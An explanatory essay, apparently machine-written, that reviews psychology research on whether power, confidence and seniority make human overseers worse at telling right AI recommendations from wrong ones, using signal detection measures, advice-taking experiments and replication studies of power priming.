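# Does Holding Power Make Human Overseers Worse at Checking AI Advice?

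## What power is, and how the checking of advice is measured

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors an AI system for wrong or unsuitable outputs and steps in when necessary. In practice, this often means that an overseer must accept, change or reject the system's recommendation before it takes effect. Some laws now require this general kind of oversight for high-risk uses. The overseer is often the most senior person available, but psychologists have reported that people who hold power, or merely feel powerful, tend to be surer of their own judgment and to take less advice. This suggests that organisations may be choosing the wrong people to check AI advice. Whether they are depends on what "power" means and what counts as checking.

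Suppose a bank uses an AI system to screen loan applications, and the system recommends refusing a loan to a small building firm. The head of lending has to sign off, with the two junior analysts who prepared the file in the room. One analyst has noticed that the system counted a loan repaid early as a missed payment, but she waits to see which way the conversation goes because the head writes her appraisal. The head knows the firm's owner, feels sure the business is sound, and overrules the system in under a minute.

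The head made the right decision without checking anything. The mistake about the repayment played no part in it, and the head might have overruled a sound refusal just as fast. An auditor who counted overrides would still see an independent-minded overseer. The head also controls other people's careers, has their respect, feels confident, has worked at the bank for a long time and knows a good deal about lending. Research has to separate these factors, because any of them could affect the quality of the checking, and not necessarily in the same direction.

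### Power, status, seniority and expertise

Power is control over resources or outcomes that other people depend on. In *Structuring Hierarchy Concepts*, Körner, Overbeck and Schütz (2025) reviewed 67 scales for measuring people's place in a hierarchy and found that social psychologists largely agree on a similar definition, asymmetric control over valued resources. The head of lending needs the analysts' work but still has power over them, because the head can replace an analyst more easily than an analyst can replace a job.

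Status is the respect a person receives from others. A promotion can give someone power immediately, but their status still depends on what other people think of them. Körner and colleagues cite research in which status made people treat others more justly, while power made them treat others less justly. They also cite a study in which people who held power without status became more punitive. So a result about "high-ranking people" may be about power or about status.

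Sense of power is the feeling of having power, and experiments can produce it in people who have none. The usual method, power priming, is to have people write about a time when they had power over someone. A student who has just done this may feel powerful for a while but still control nothing. A manager who controls a large budget but expects to lose every argument with the board has power without feeling powerful.

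Studies do not always separate having power from feeling powerful. In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (2011), See, Morrison and colleagues asked working professionals about their discretion over salaries, their authority to hire and fire, and how much power they had in general. For a laboratory task, they asked students how far they agreed with statements such as "I think I have a great deal of power". The salary question comes close to measuring the kind of power the head of lending has, but a student can agree with that statement without being able to affect anybody's pay.

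Seniority is rank or length of service. A records clerk with thirty years in the same job is senior by length of service but has very little power. More often, seniority comes with power, status and experience, which makes it the hardest of these terms to interpret. If senior people check advice badly, their seniority alone doesn't explain why.

Expertise is knowledge and skill that make a person's judgment on the matter at hand more accurate. A newly appointed health minister may be able to stop a hospital algorithm without knowing whether its error rate is good or bad. A statistician whom everyone consults may be able to find the algorithm's errors but have no authority to stop it. Effective oversight needs both abilities, though they can come from different people. Respect is also a poor guide to who has expertise. Körner and colleagues treat competence as one of several sources of status,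 so a widely respected person may still be wrong about, for example, loans.

### The weight a person puts on advice

Most research on advice uses a three-step task, which researchers call the judge–advisor system. A person makes a first estimate, sees somebody else's estimate, and then gives a final one. In one of the studies by See and colleagues, 63 undergraduates estimated the tuition fees of seven American universities, saw what they took to be another student's answers, and could then revise their own. The result for each question is the weight on advice:

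weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If the first estimate is 100, the advice is 140 and the final estimate is 110, the person has moved 10 of the 40 points toward the advice, and the weight is 0.25. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1.

Some answers fall outside that range. Somebody who reacts against the advice by moving from 100 down to 90 has a weight of −0.25, which researchers commonly record as 0. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) point out in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* that this practice hides people who move away from advice and biases the average upwards. It is a problem for research on power because a boss who reacts against a suggestion gets the same score as one who never considered it. The formula also fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because it then divides by zero,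 and these are the cases in which a mistake shared by overseer and machine can go unnoticed.

Across 129 datasets and 17,296 people, Bailey and colleagues found that people gave advice an average weight of 0.39. Many researchers treat 0.5 as the sensible benchmark when there is no sign that either estimate is better, because averaging two independent estimates tends to cancel some of the error in each. By that standard, people give advice too little weight. The weight depended most on how good the adviser sounded. It was 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. The researchers could code the advice's actual accuracy for only 35% of the effects, and they left accuracy out of their main analysis of what predicts the weight. Their pooled results therefore show much more about what persuades people than about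 whether the advice deserved the weight it got.

An average can also hide how people treat advice from one question to the next. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, note that a mean weight of 0.3 could come from someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30%. Their 89 participants, who judged the mix of blue and orange dots on a screen with advice from a machine, mostly compromised between their own estimate and the machine's. Approvals leave less room for compromise. The head of lending can approve or refuse the loan, so one would expect advice to be accepted or rejected outright.

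### Why the weight on advice does not measure scrutiny

Scrutiny is checking that separates good advice from bad. The simplest way to measure it is to subtract the rate at which a person accepts wrong advice from the rate at which they accept right advice.

Two hypothetical overseers, Archer and Bell, each review the same 100 AI recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and each accepts 60. Archer accepts 48 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones, which is 60% of each and no better than accepting at random. Bell accepts 57 right ones and only 3 wrong ones. If an acceptance counts as a weight of 1 and a rejection as 0, both give the advice an average weight of 0.6, although only Bell is checking it.

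A third overseer, Cole, accepts 40 right recommendations and 1 wrong one. Cole uses much less advice than Bell, but does Cole check it less well?

Signal detection theory describes decisions made on uncertain evidence. It splits performance into two parts, the ability to tell one state of the world from another and the general readiness to say yes. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a memory test in which a person sees 25 faces, all studied earlier, and answers "yes, I saw this one" every time. The score is perfect, but the person may have an excellent memory or may remember none of the faces and simply say yes to everything. To find out which, the test must include new faces.

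*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying this framework to people who oversee AI. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors, and response bias is how readily the person reports an error given the evidence. In the standard formulas, H is the share of right recommendations that the overseer accepts, and F is the share of wrong recommendations that the overseer accepts. Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0.

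ability to tell right from wrong: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold for accepting: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination. A higher c means that the person demands more evidence before saying yes.

| Overseer | Right accepted (of 80) | Wrong accepted (of 20) | Gap in acceptance rates | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archer | 48 (60%) | 12 (60%) | 0 points | 0 | −0.25 |
| Bell | 57 (71%) | 3 (15%) | 56 points | 1.60 | 0.24 |
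| Cole | 40 (50%) | 1 (5%) | 45 points | 1.64 | 0.82 |

Judged by d′, Cole tells right advice from wrong about as well as Bell does but is harder to convince. Cole's acceptance rates for right and wrong advice are still closer together than Bell's, so the gap between those rates is a fair comparison only for people with roughly similar thresholds. Wixted criticizes percentages of correct answers for the same reason.

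A strict threshold also leads an overseer to reject more correct recommendations. Bell handles 74 of the 100 cases correctly, Cole 59 and Archer 56. Cole does better than Bell only where accepting a wrong recommendation does more than eight and a half times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That may be true of a drug dose, but it probably isn't true of most small-business loans.

The same logic limits what an advice experiment can show. In the tuition study by See and colleagues, the "other student's" figures were the true fees, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. That is a reasonable way to test whether people take good advice. But the study couldn't show whether participants scrutinized the advice, because there was no bad advice to reject, and someone who copied every figure without thinking would have had nearly perfect final answers.

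Discrimination and threshold can vary separately, so measuring accuracy alone can miss a change in threshold. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of which were planted to mislead. Some participants worked alone, and others had help based on AI outputs that were right 70% of the time. Those who received a recommendation said "present" on weaker evidence than those who worked alone, but overall accuracy did not differ detectably. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold. The participants were lay people solving word puzzles, and their threshold for seeing a theme is not quite the same as a threshold for trusting the AI.

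These measures assume that somebody can say which recommendations were wrong. When the question is whether a recommendation was fair, the answer depends partly on the standard chosen. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses an example from Langer and colleagues in which ten men and ten women apply for a job and an AI system picks four men and three women for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's. One standard counts that as unfair and another may not, and the overseer or the overseer's boss may choose the standard. Nobody can score an overseer's scrutiny if the overseer chooses the standard afterwards.

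### Accepting too much, rejecting too much, and being too sure

Over-reliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Archer accepts 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations and rejects 32 of the 80 right ones, so the same person can often do both. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. They argue that agreement with the AI cannot establish appropriate reliance, because people who go along with an accurate system will do well without judging its advice. Of the 22 studies they found that measured appropriate reliance objectively, 20 used novices, so these studies provide little basis for conclusions about heads of department.

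Some researchers count errors more narrowly, by whether the person was right before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as giving up a correct first answer for a wrong one from the AI, and the opposite error as keeping a wrong first answer when the AI was right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports both errors for teams answering questions with two AI advisers. The teams missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from the AI, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. The rate at which they were misled rose above 10% when both systems agreed on a wrong answer. This method requires a recorded first answer, but in an ordinary approval step the overseer sees the recommendation before forming any view.

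In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish reliance from trust because reliance is something people do, whatever they feel about the system. They note that people may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. For example, a head of lending who thinks little of the software may still approve many of its recommendations to get through the work faster.

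The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. In aviation and monitoring work it takes two forms: people miss problems that the system failed to flag, and they act on its bad advice. The report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. The size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The report's list of remedies includes greater accountability, designs that make people think slowly, and "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff have become too reliant on the system.

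None of that obviously describes a powerful person who resists advice. If power makes people harder to persuade, it might even protect them from automation bias, but that would help only if the recommendations they rejected were mostly wrong. One person could also make both mistakes, dismissing the machine's advice when it contradicts a settled opinion and accepting it unchecked when they haven't formed one.

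Overconfidence is being surer of one's judgment than its accuracy warrants, and it comes in three forms. People may overestimate their own score, as when a student thinks five of seven tuition guesses were close but only two were. They may wrongly believe that they did better than the adviser. Or they may give ranges that are too narrow. If someone gives ten ranges and is 90% sure of each, about nine should contain the true figure, but often far fewer do. A person can show one form without the others. Overseers who rank themselves above the system have a reason to discount its recommendations, while those whose ranges are too narrow will see sound recommendations outside them as blunders. A questionnaire that asks only "how confident are you?" cannot distinguish the three forms, and high confidence is justified in someone who is usually right.

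### The argument against the senior checker

With these terms in place, the case against leaving the check to the most senior person has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Power lowers people's use of advice and raises their confidence.
2. This is a loss of scrutiny: powerful people become worse at telling good advice from bad.
3. The effect carries over from human advisers to AI.
4. The experience that usually comes with seniority does not make up for it.
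5. Time pressure makes it worse, and so do subordinates who keep quiet.

Therefore the most senior person should not be the only one who checks.

Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, though this is the easiest step to take without noticing. An overseer who gives advice less weight may be scrutinizing it worse than before, equally well or better, and higher confidence does not show which. If premise 1 is true and premise 2 is false, the senior overseer is more like Cole than Archer, letting few wrong recommendations through but rejecting half of the right ones.

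## Experiments on power, confidence and the use of advice

Most of the evidence that power lowers people's use of advice comes from two groups of researchers, who published eight studies in 2011 and 2012. A third group ran five experiments on power and overconfidence at about the same time. Nearly all of these studies measured how far people moved toward advice, or how much money they staked on their own answers. Only a few varied the quality of the advice or the adviser, and these are the most useful for judging whether power affects scrutiny.

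### How far power lowers the weight on advice

See and colleagues first studied 208 people who were about to start a business degree, most of whom still worked full-time. They were 28 years old on average and had about seven direct reports each. They rated their own power and confidence, and about four coworkers rated how open each of them was to other people's input. Those who reported more power got lower ratings for taking advice (β = −.12, p = .03), where β is the change in the rating, in standard deviations, when power rises by one standard deviation and the control variables stay the same. A move from the bottom to the top of the six-point power scale corresponded to a drop of about a quarter of a point on the six-point advice scale.

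The effect is small and depends on the controls. The raw correlation between power and advice taking was −.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation and could easily be chance. The relationship was statistically significant in an analysis that controlled for gender, how long the coworkers had known the person, and whether they thought the person was a good leader. The last control makes sense because people who like a colleague may rate them highly on everything. But coworkers also rated good leaders as much better at taking advice, so the result compares powerful people with less powerful colleagues whom coworkers considered equally good leaders. The researchers also left out ratings from direct reports, who would have known best how the person treated their advice.

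A survey also can't show the direction of causation. *Overconfidence and the Pursuit of High-Status Positions* (Mayoral, Ronay and Oostrom, 2024) cites earlier evidence that overconfident people are more likely to become leaders. If so, some powerful people may have trusted their own judgment too much before they gained power.

The study in which 63 students estimated tuition fees has a similar problem. Students who rated their own power one point higher on a seven-point scale gave advice 0.06 less weight on average, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the first estimates. They were also more confident in those estimates. But students who agree with "If I want to, I get to make the decisions" may simply be self-assured, which could explain both their confidence and their reluctance to change their estimates.

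See and colleagues tested whether power itself makes a difference by randomly assigning 254 adults to one of three writing tasks. The participants first looked at photographs of three jars of coins and estimated how much money each contained. One group then wrote for two minutes about a time when they had power, another about a time when they lacked it, and a control group about their meals over the previous three days. Everyone then rated their confidence in their earlier estimates, saw another person's estimates and gave final answers.

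| Writing task | Weight on advice | Confidence in first estimates (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Having power | .19 | 4.32 |
| Meals (control) | .26 | 3.96 |
| Lacking power | .28 | 3.90 |

The group who wrote about having power used advice less than both other groups, which did not differ reliably from each other. So feeling powerful seems to have lowered the use of advice below its ordinary level, which is a more useful finding than a gap between people who feel powerful and those who feel powerless. The difference is modest, though. Someone who first guessed $20 and then saw an adviser guess $30 would have moved to about $21.90 after writing about power and about $22.60 after writing about meals.

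The three groups' first estimates were about equally accurate, so better judgment didn't justify the extra confidence. The powerful group didn't think less of the adviser than the powerless group did, which suggests that power had changed how they saw themselves.

As in the tuition study, the adviser's figures were the correct answers, so this experiment couldn't test scrutiny either.

### What ignoring advice cost

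In their last study, See and colleagues used advice that was sometimes wrong. They had 126 students write about having or lacking power, estimate the seven tuition fees, and revise their answers after seeing figures that real students had given in an earlier session. The powerful group again gave advice less weight (.19 against .25) and were more confident. They were also more overconfident, overestimating how many of their seven answers were within $2,000 of the truth by an average of 2.84, compared with 2.14 for the powerless group.

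The powerful group's final estimates were off by $10,015 on average, compared with $8,748 for the powerless group. In their discussion, See and colleagues call this a significant loss of accuracy, but the p-value was .086. This means that if power made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 9 times in 100, and psychologists usually call a result significant only if it would appear fewer than 5 times in 100.

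They found clearer evidence when they compared each group with what it could have achieved by always averaging its own estimates with the adviser's. The powerful group fell short by $1,542 and the powerless group by about $498 (p = .013). This is good evidence that the powerful group gained less from the advice, but weaker evidence about scrutiny, because averaging every time requires no checking.

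The difference in average weight also seems too small to explain the whole gap. If an adviser's figure was $10,000 away from a student's first estimate, giving it 0.06 more weight would change the final answer by $600. The powerful group may have started out slightly further from the truth by chance, since a statistically insignificant difference can still amount to several hundred dollars. Or the powerless group may have moved further toward the advice when it was good and less when it was bad. That would be a real difference in scrutiny, and the researchers could have checked for it because they had a first estimate, a piece of advice and a true fee for every question, but they reported only each group's average weight.

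### Expert and novice advisers

Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, came closer to testing scrutiny by varying how good the adviser appeared to be. In their first, simpler experiment, 107 students guessed the weights of three people from photographs. Each student then wrote about having power, being in someone else's power or a trip to the supermarket, and guessed again after seeing another person's estimates. All the advice was within 5% of the true weight, and students earned a dollar for each guess within ten pounds of it. Those who had written about having power ignored the advice completely on 65.6% of their judgments, compared with 34.2% in the control group and 25.7% in the powerless group.

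The powerless group also replaced their own answer with the adviser's 37.8% of the time, against 8.1% for the control group and 3.0% for the powerful group. So in this experiment, unlike the one with the coin jars, feeling powerless also changed how people used advice. This makes comparisons without a control group harder to interpret. An organisation choosing an overseer usually chooses between a senior person and an ordinary colleague, and the colleague is probably more like the control group than the powerless group, who had just spent several minutes recalling a time when someone had power over them.

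The next experiment again used jars of coins, with 132 students and no control group. Some students learned that their adviser had done ten practice rounds with feedback, while the others heard nothing about practice. The powerless students gave advice an average weight of .63 and the powerful students .14. That gap of .49 is more than five times the gap See and colleagues found between their powerful and powerless groups on a similar coin task. Its size is a reason for caution, apart from whether other laboratories can reproduce it.

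The third experiment, with 199 students, returned to guessing people's weights. The researchers described the adviser either as among the top 5% of earlier participants or as average, and called the average adviser a novice. In both experiments, powerless students ignored the better adviser much less often than the novice, while powerful students ignored the two at similar rates.

| Adviser | Powerful students ignored the advice | Powerless students ignored the advice |
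|---|---|---|
| No practice mentioned | 67.7% | 23.3% |
| Ten practice rounds | 75.5% | 9.4% |
| Average performer | 53.3% | 31.0% |
| Top 5% | 56.0% | 6.7% |

People seem to have become worse at telling good advisers from average ones, as well as harder to convince. If they had only become harder to convince, they should still have followed the top performer more often than the average one. In the bank example, this would be like the head of lending trusting a thoroughly tested system no more than an untested one.

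But in each comparison the better and worse advisers gave the same figures, and only their descriptions differed. The powerful students failed to use a good clue about whom to believe, which is different from failing to notice a mistake. Someone who studied the photograph carefully and judged the adviser's number on its merits would have treated the two advisers alike, as would someone who ignored them both. An overseer who knows a system's overall accuracy still has to find out which recommendations are wrong, and none of these experiments tested that ability.

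The control group in the third experiment also weakens the result. Its members gave the top performer only slightly more weight than the average one, and the difference could have been chance (p = .10). The clearest contrast was therefore between powerful and powerless students. The powerless students may have been unusually eager to defer to an expert, so the experiment gives much less support to the claim that power makes people worse than normal at recognizing one.

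In their final experiment, Tost and colleagues had all 202 participants write about having power. Before showing the advice, they told half that they would later cooperate with the adviser and half that they would compete. Those who expected to compete ignored novices 37.0% of the time and experts 38.7% of the time. Those who expected to cooperate ignored novices 36% of the time but experts only 15.1%.

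Expecting to cooperate made these people more open only to the advisers who had earned it. For an overseer, that is better than giving all advice more weight. The result also suggests that any loss of the ability to tell good advisers from bad ones depends on how people with power see the adviser, and that it may be fairly easy to undo. However, all the participants expected either to compete or to cooperate, so the experiment can't show how powerful people would have behaved without either expectation.

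### Overconfident bets

Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues (2012), in *Power and Overconfident Decision-Making*, studied confidence but gave participants no advice. In three of their five experiments, participants wrote about memories of power. The fourth measured the power people had at work, and the fifth assigned people to high-power or low-power roles. All five experiments linked power to overconfident decisions that lost money, although the last two did so only under certain conditions.

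In one of the experiments with written memories, participants answered six factual questions and bet on how accurate their knowledge was. The University of Southern California reported in *Does power cloud one's ability to make good decisions?* (2012) that those who had recalled having power lost money, while those who had recalled lacking it bet more cautiously and lost none. Fast described the mistake as over-precision, or overestimating how accurate one's knowledge is. This form of overconfidence differs from the inflated scores that See and colleagues found.

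Fast and colleagues also found two conditions under which the effect vanished. When they measured people's power at work, it predicted overconfidence only if something had brought that power to mind. In the experiment with assigned roles, they asked participants yes-or-no questions about leadership, gave them false scores at random, and told the low scorers that they might not be as competent as others. Powerful participants lost more money on trivia bets than less powerful ones, except among the low scorers.

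Fast and colleagues concluded that power leads to overconfidence only when it makes people feel powerful. If they are right, rank is a poor predictor of who will be overconfident at a given moment. A head of lending reviewing the fortieth file of the afternoon may not be thinking about rank, but may feel very powerful an hour later in front of the board.

Making senior people doubt themselves could also do harm. Cho and Fast (2012), in *Power, Defensive Denigration, and the Assuaging Effect of Gratitude Expression*, gave people discouraging feedback about their competence and found that those with power responded by belittling their partners' competence. The effect weakened when subordinates thanked them for earlier help. An overseer made to doubt their own competence might therefore bet more carefully but also think less of the analyst who found the mistake.

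### Why power might have these effects

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which predict different effects on scrutiny. The simplest is that power makes people surer of their own answers, so they see less reason to change them, whoever the adviser is. In all four of their studies, See and colleagues found that confidence statistically accounted for part or all of the link between power and the use of advice. This confidence should mostly raise the threshold for accepting advice, producing strict but discerning overseers like Cole.

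In the coin-jar experiment, confidence accounted for only a small part of the effect, so something else probably contributed. See and colleagues ruled out a reduced ability to take other people's point of view, and in the tuition study they ruled out mood. In their last study, both groups became more confident after seeing the advice, including the powerful students who had barely used it. They suggest that people may take standing by an answer as a sign that it was right. An overseer who overrules a system many times might grow more confident in the same way, even without learning how the cases turned out.

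Competitiveness should do more damage. Tost and colleagues argue that an expert's knowledge threatens powerful people's standing, so they try to prove that they know better. With a top-performing adviser, powerful students rated their own competitiveness at 5.70 out of 7, while powerless students rated theirs at 4.32. With an average adviser, the ratings were 5.04 and 4.82. If this explanation is correct, power makes people resist advice most when it is most likely to be right, which would directly reduce their discrimination between good and bad advice.

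The evidence for this sequence is weaker than it seems from the ratings. In that experiment, the students rated their competitiveness and confidence only after giving their final answers, so they may have been explaining to themselves why they had ignored an expert. The questions were also about competition in general, such as whether competing against an opponent would be enjoyable, and did not mention the adviser. The experiment on cooperation partly addresses the problem because the researchers changed participants' expectations before showing them the advice. They also asked half the participants about their confidence before the final estimates, and the timing made no substantial difference to the results.

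A third explanation is that power gives people an exaggerated sense of control. *Power and the Illusion of Control*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes experiments in which people who felt powerful believed they could influence outcomes that depended largely on chance. When participants could choose who would roll a die for a prize, everyone who had recalled having power chose to roll it themselves, but fewer than 70% of the others did. People who expect things to go well when they are in control have less reason to consult an adviser, and may worry less about rejecting advice that turns out to be right. This could explain quick overrides, but it doesn't predict whether people will override good recommendations or bad ones.

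Power's effect on scrutiny may depend on when people feel powerful. Briñol, Petty and colleagues (2007), in *The effects of message recipients' power before and after persuasion*, proposed that power makes people more confident in whatever they are already thinking. If people feel powerful before reading an argument, they become surer of their existing opinions and read less carefully, so the argument's strength has less effect on whether they are persuaded. If they feel powerful after reading it, they become surer of their thoughts about the argument, so its strength has more effect. The researchers found both patterns.

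This comes close to measuring scrutiny, because it compares people's responses to good and bad reasons. It also means that power has no single effect on checking. A head of lending who feels in charge before opening the file may skim the analysis, while one who works through the repayment history before thinking about their authority to refuse the loan might act more firmly on what the file showed. But Briñol and colleagues measured attitudes toward persuasive messages, and an attitude toward a proposal usually can't be right or wrong in the way a repayment record can.

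In the advice experiments by See and colleagues, people committed to an answer before they saw anybody else's. See and colleagues suggest that if the advice came first, people would have no answer of their own to feel confident about, and the powerful and the powerless might end up similarly close to the advice. In ordinary approvals, the advice does come first. See and colleagues also recommended testing yes-or-no decisions, which their estimation tasks did not cover. An experiment on power that resembled an ordinary approval would need to show the advice first and ask for a yes-or-no answer.

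### Focus, independence and responsibility

There is also a serious argument that power should improve the use of advice. See and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, powerful people paid more attention to information that served their goals and were better at ignoring distractions. If their goal is an accurate answer, they should take good advice more readily than others. See and colleagues considered this prediction before running their studies and decided that the evidence, on balance, supported the opposite one.

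Their results agreed even when participants had a financial reason to be accurate. In the last tuition experiment, the researchers offered about half of the students a chance to win a $50 gift card for being among the ten most accurate. The offer had no detectable effect on the results. Tost and colleagues paid for accurate answers throughout, and their powerful students still ignored good advice more than half the time. But a few dollars may not be enough to make accuracy people's main goal. A doctor checking a dose or a banker approving a large loan has much more at stake, and perhaps power does sharpen attention in such cases.

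Power also makes people more independent. See and colleagues describe experiments by Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2008) in which people who felt powerful copied less from examples when drawing and were more willing to admit disliking a tedious task that others had praised. An overseer needs some of this independence, especially when a wrong recommendation comes with a confident explanation. But See and colleagues point out that expressing an honest opinion is different from estimating a fact. Other people's opinions can't show that a person enjoyed a boring task, but a second estimate of a tuition fee contains information about the fee.

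In a study of company leaders, *Nurturing overconfidence*, Vitanova (2021) found that those with more power were more likely to be overconfident, but also that overconfidence went with better company performance. A bold leader may do well by taking opportunities that others miss but still check a file carelessly. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Narcissistic Leaders Are Prone to Overconfidence*, the link between narcissism and overconfidence is especially strong when narcissistic people feel powerful. Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, reviewed the wider literature and wrote that the full effects of power on decision-making were still not well understood.

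How people think about their power may matter as much as how much of it they have. De Wit, Scheepers and colleagues (2017), in *Whether Power Holders Construe Their Power as Responsibility or Opportunity*, distinguished between seeing power mainly as an opportunity to do what one wants and seeing it mainly as a set of duties. They asked 49 supervisors in Australia, Malaysia and Israel how they saw their power, and asked their subordinates how readily the supervisors took advice. Feeling powerful had no overall relationship with taking advice, and was associated with taking less advice only among supervisors who saw their power as an opportunity. The sample is small for an analysis with nine control variables, but the subordinates' ratings fill a gap left by See and colleagues.

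De Wit and colleagues then recruited 217 people in positions of power in Chile and the Netherlands and analysed data from 199 of them. Participants estimated the prices of a holiday, office furniture and a business degree. One group then wrote about a time at work when their power felt like a responsibility, another about a time when it gave them opportunities, and a control group about their last working day. Afterwards they all saw estimates that supposedly came from experts in each field. Those who had written about responsibility took more advice than those who had written about opportunity (p = .013). They also took somewhat more than the control group, but that difference was less certain (p = .088).

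The pattern was stronger in a laboratory experiment with 75 students, in which the researchers analysed data from 72. They made every student a "team captain" with the final say over the team's answers and over how to divide any prize. They described this role to some students as a responsibility and to others as an opportunity, and gave a control group only a brief description. Students who were told the role was a responsibility took more advice than either of the other groups, even though the adviser was a teammate with no special expertise. They felt just as powerful and as confident in their estimates as the others, and they were no less competitive. The only proposed explanation that fitted the results was that they valued the advice more.

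So confidence can't fully explain whether powerful people use advice. A powerful person can remain equally sure of an answer and still listen if they think other people's input is worth having. However, De Wit and colleagues asked how valuable the advice was only after the students had decided whether to use it, which may have led those who used it to rate it more highly. Neither experiment included a powerless group, so the results show that powerful people differ in how much they use advice, but not whether a sense of responsibility would make them use it as much as people without power do.

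Both experiments used only correct advice, so they can't show whether people who felt responsible would also have rejected more bad advice. The researchers' reasoning gives some cause to doubt this, because they expected people who see power as a duty to find it a burden and to welcome advice as a relief. A head of lending who feels that way might read the analysts' notes more carefully, or might be glad to let the system decide.

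## How far the power experiments can be trusted

In most of the advice experiments, participants only wrote about having or lacking power; their actual power didn't change. Attributing the differences between the groups to power requires some trust in this method, and other psychologists have found reasons to be careful with it.

### Power or powerlessness

Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 studies from psychology, management and marketing journals. Of these, 64.4% compared people high in power with people low in power but had no control group, 18.6% compared one of these groups with a control group, and only 17.0% included all three.

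Without a control group, researchers can't tell whether high power or low power caused a difference. Suppose powerful people give advice a weight of .20 and powerless people give it .40. If the control group also gives it .40, power makes people less open to advice. But if the control group gives it .20, power has no effect, and feeling powerless makes people defer. Only the first case is a reason to doubt senior checkers. In studies that compared only high and low power, researchers still attributed the result to high power in 52.5% of cases and to low power in just 6.2%.

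The same design can also hide an effect. In their own experiments, Schaerer and colleagues found that people high and low in power were equally inclined to objectify others (treat them as means to an end). They argue that any unequal relationship can encourage objectification. If so, researchers who left out people of equal power would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that power was irrelevant.

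The advice experiments do better than most of this literature. The coin-jar experiment by See and colleagues had a control group. Powerful and powerless participants differed in the weight they gave advice, and nearly four-fifths of that gap lay between the powerful and the control group. In the first experiment by Tost and colleagues, the proportion was almost the same for ignoring advice completely. For copying the adviser's answer outright, though, about 85% of the gap lay between the powerless and the control group. So even within one experiment, which group changed depends on the behaviour.

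Two of the experiments where a control group would have been most useful didn't have one. The last study by See and colleagues was their only experiment in which the advice could be wrong, and it compared only powerful and powerless students. The powerful students gained less from the advice, but that may be because the powerless students were unusually willing to use it. The second experiment by Tost and colleagues, which found the large gap between weights of .14 and .63, also had no control group. The average in the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues was .39, about halfway between those figures. This suggests that both groups may have differed from normal, but the tasks in the meta-analysis vary too much for a firm comparison.

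### When other researchers repeated the priming

Power priming shares its name with social priming, a family of methods with a poor replication record. In social priming, researchers use a cue to bring an idea to mind and then test whether it influences behaviour. In a famous example, students who had unscrambled sentences containing words about old age walked down a corridor more slowly. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 close replication attempts. Only 17% produced a statistically significant result in the original direction.

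Teams that included one of the original study's authors succeeded in 12 of 18 replication attempts, while independent teams failed in all 52 of theirs. The average effect in the independent replications was d = 0.002, where d is the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. Original authors may know details of the procedure that other people miss, but they also have more to lose if the effect doesn't replicate.

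There is a reasonable case that writing about past power doesn't belong with these methods. Participants know what they are thinking about, and they spend several minutes on a real event and how it felt. This is closer to asking people to recall a sad event to make them sad than to slipping a few words about old age into a puzzle, so one would expect it to have a stronger effect.

The experiments still assume that a short exercise will change how people handle an unrelated task, such as guessing the value of coins in a jar. If the exercise is obvious, participants may also guess that the study is about power and behave as they think powerful people should. Sturm and Antonakis raised this concern about the writing task. The failures of social priming are therefore a reason to doubt power priming, but replications of power priming itself are better evidence.

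Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, repeated a study in which people putted golf balls better after writing about having power. The original effect was d = 0.71, large enough that a randomly chosen member of the powerful group would beat a randomly chosen member of the control group about 69% of the time. Cusack and colleagues ran two golf experiments and two online experiments in which people traced drawings seen in a mirror. Across 603 people they found d = 0.09, which would reduce that figure to about 53%. The plausible range for the effect ran from slightly below zero to 0.22.

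In the first golf experiment, the writing task may not have worked. Independent raters scored the powerful group's essays much higher for power, at an average of 5.43 out of 8 against 1.25 for the control group. But when the participants rated how much they had felt in charge of the events they described, the groups averaged 3.53 and 3.27 out of 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So people can write convincingly about having power without reporting that they felt especially powerful at the time.

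In the second golf experiment, the powerful group did report feeling more in charge, so a failed writing task is a less likely explanation for the results. They sank 2.31 of eight putts on average, compared with 1.71 for the control group, but that difference could also be chance (p = .11). Still, putting has little in common with deciding whether to believe an adviser, and power could affect one without affecting the other.

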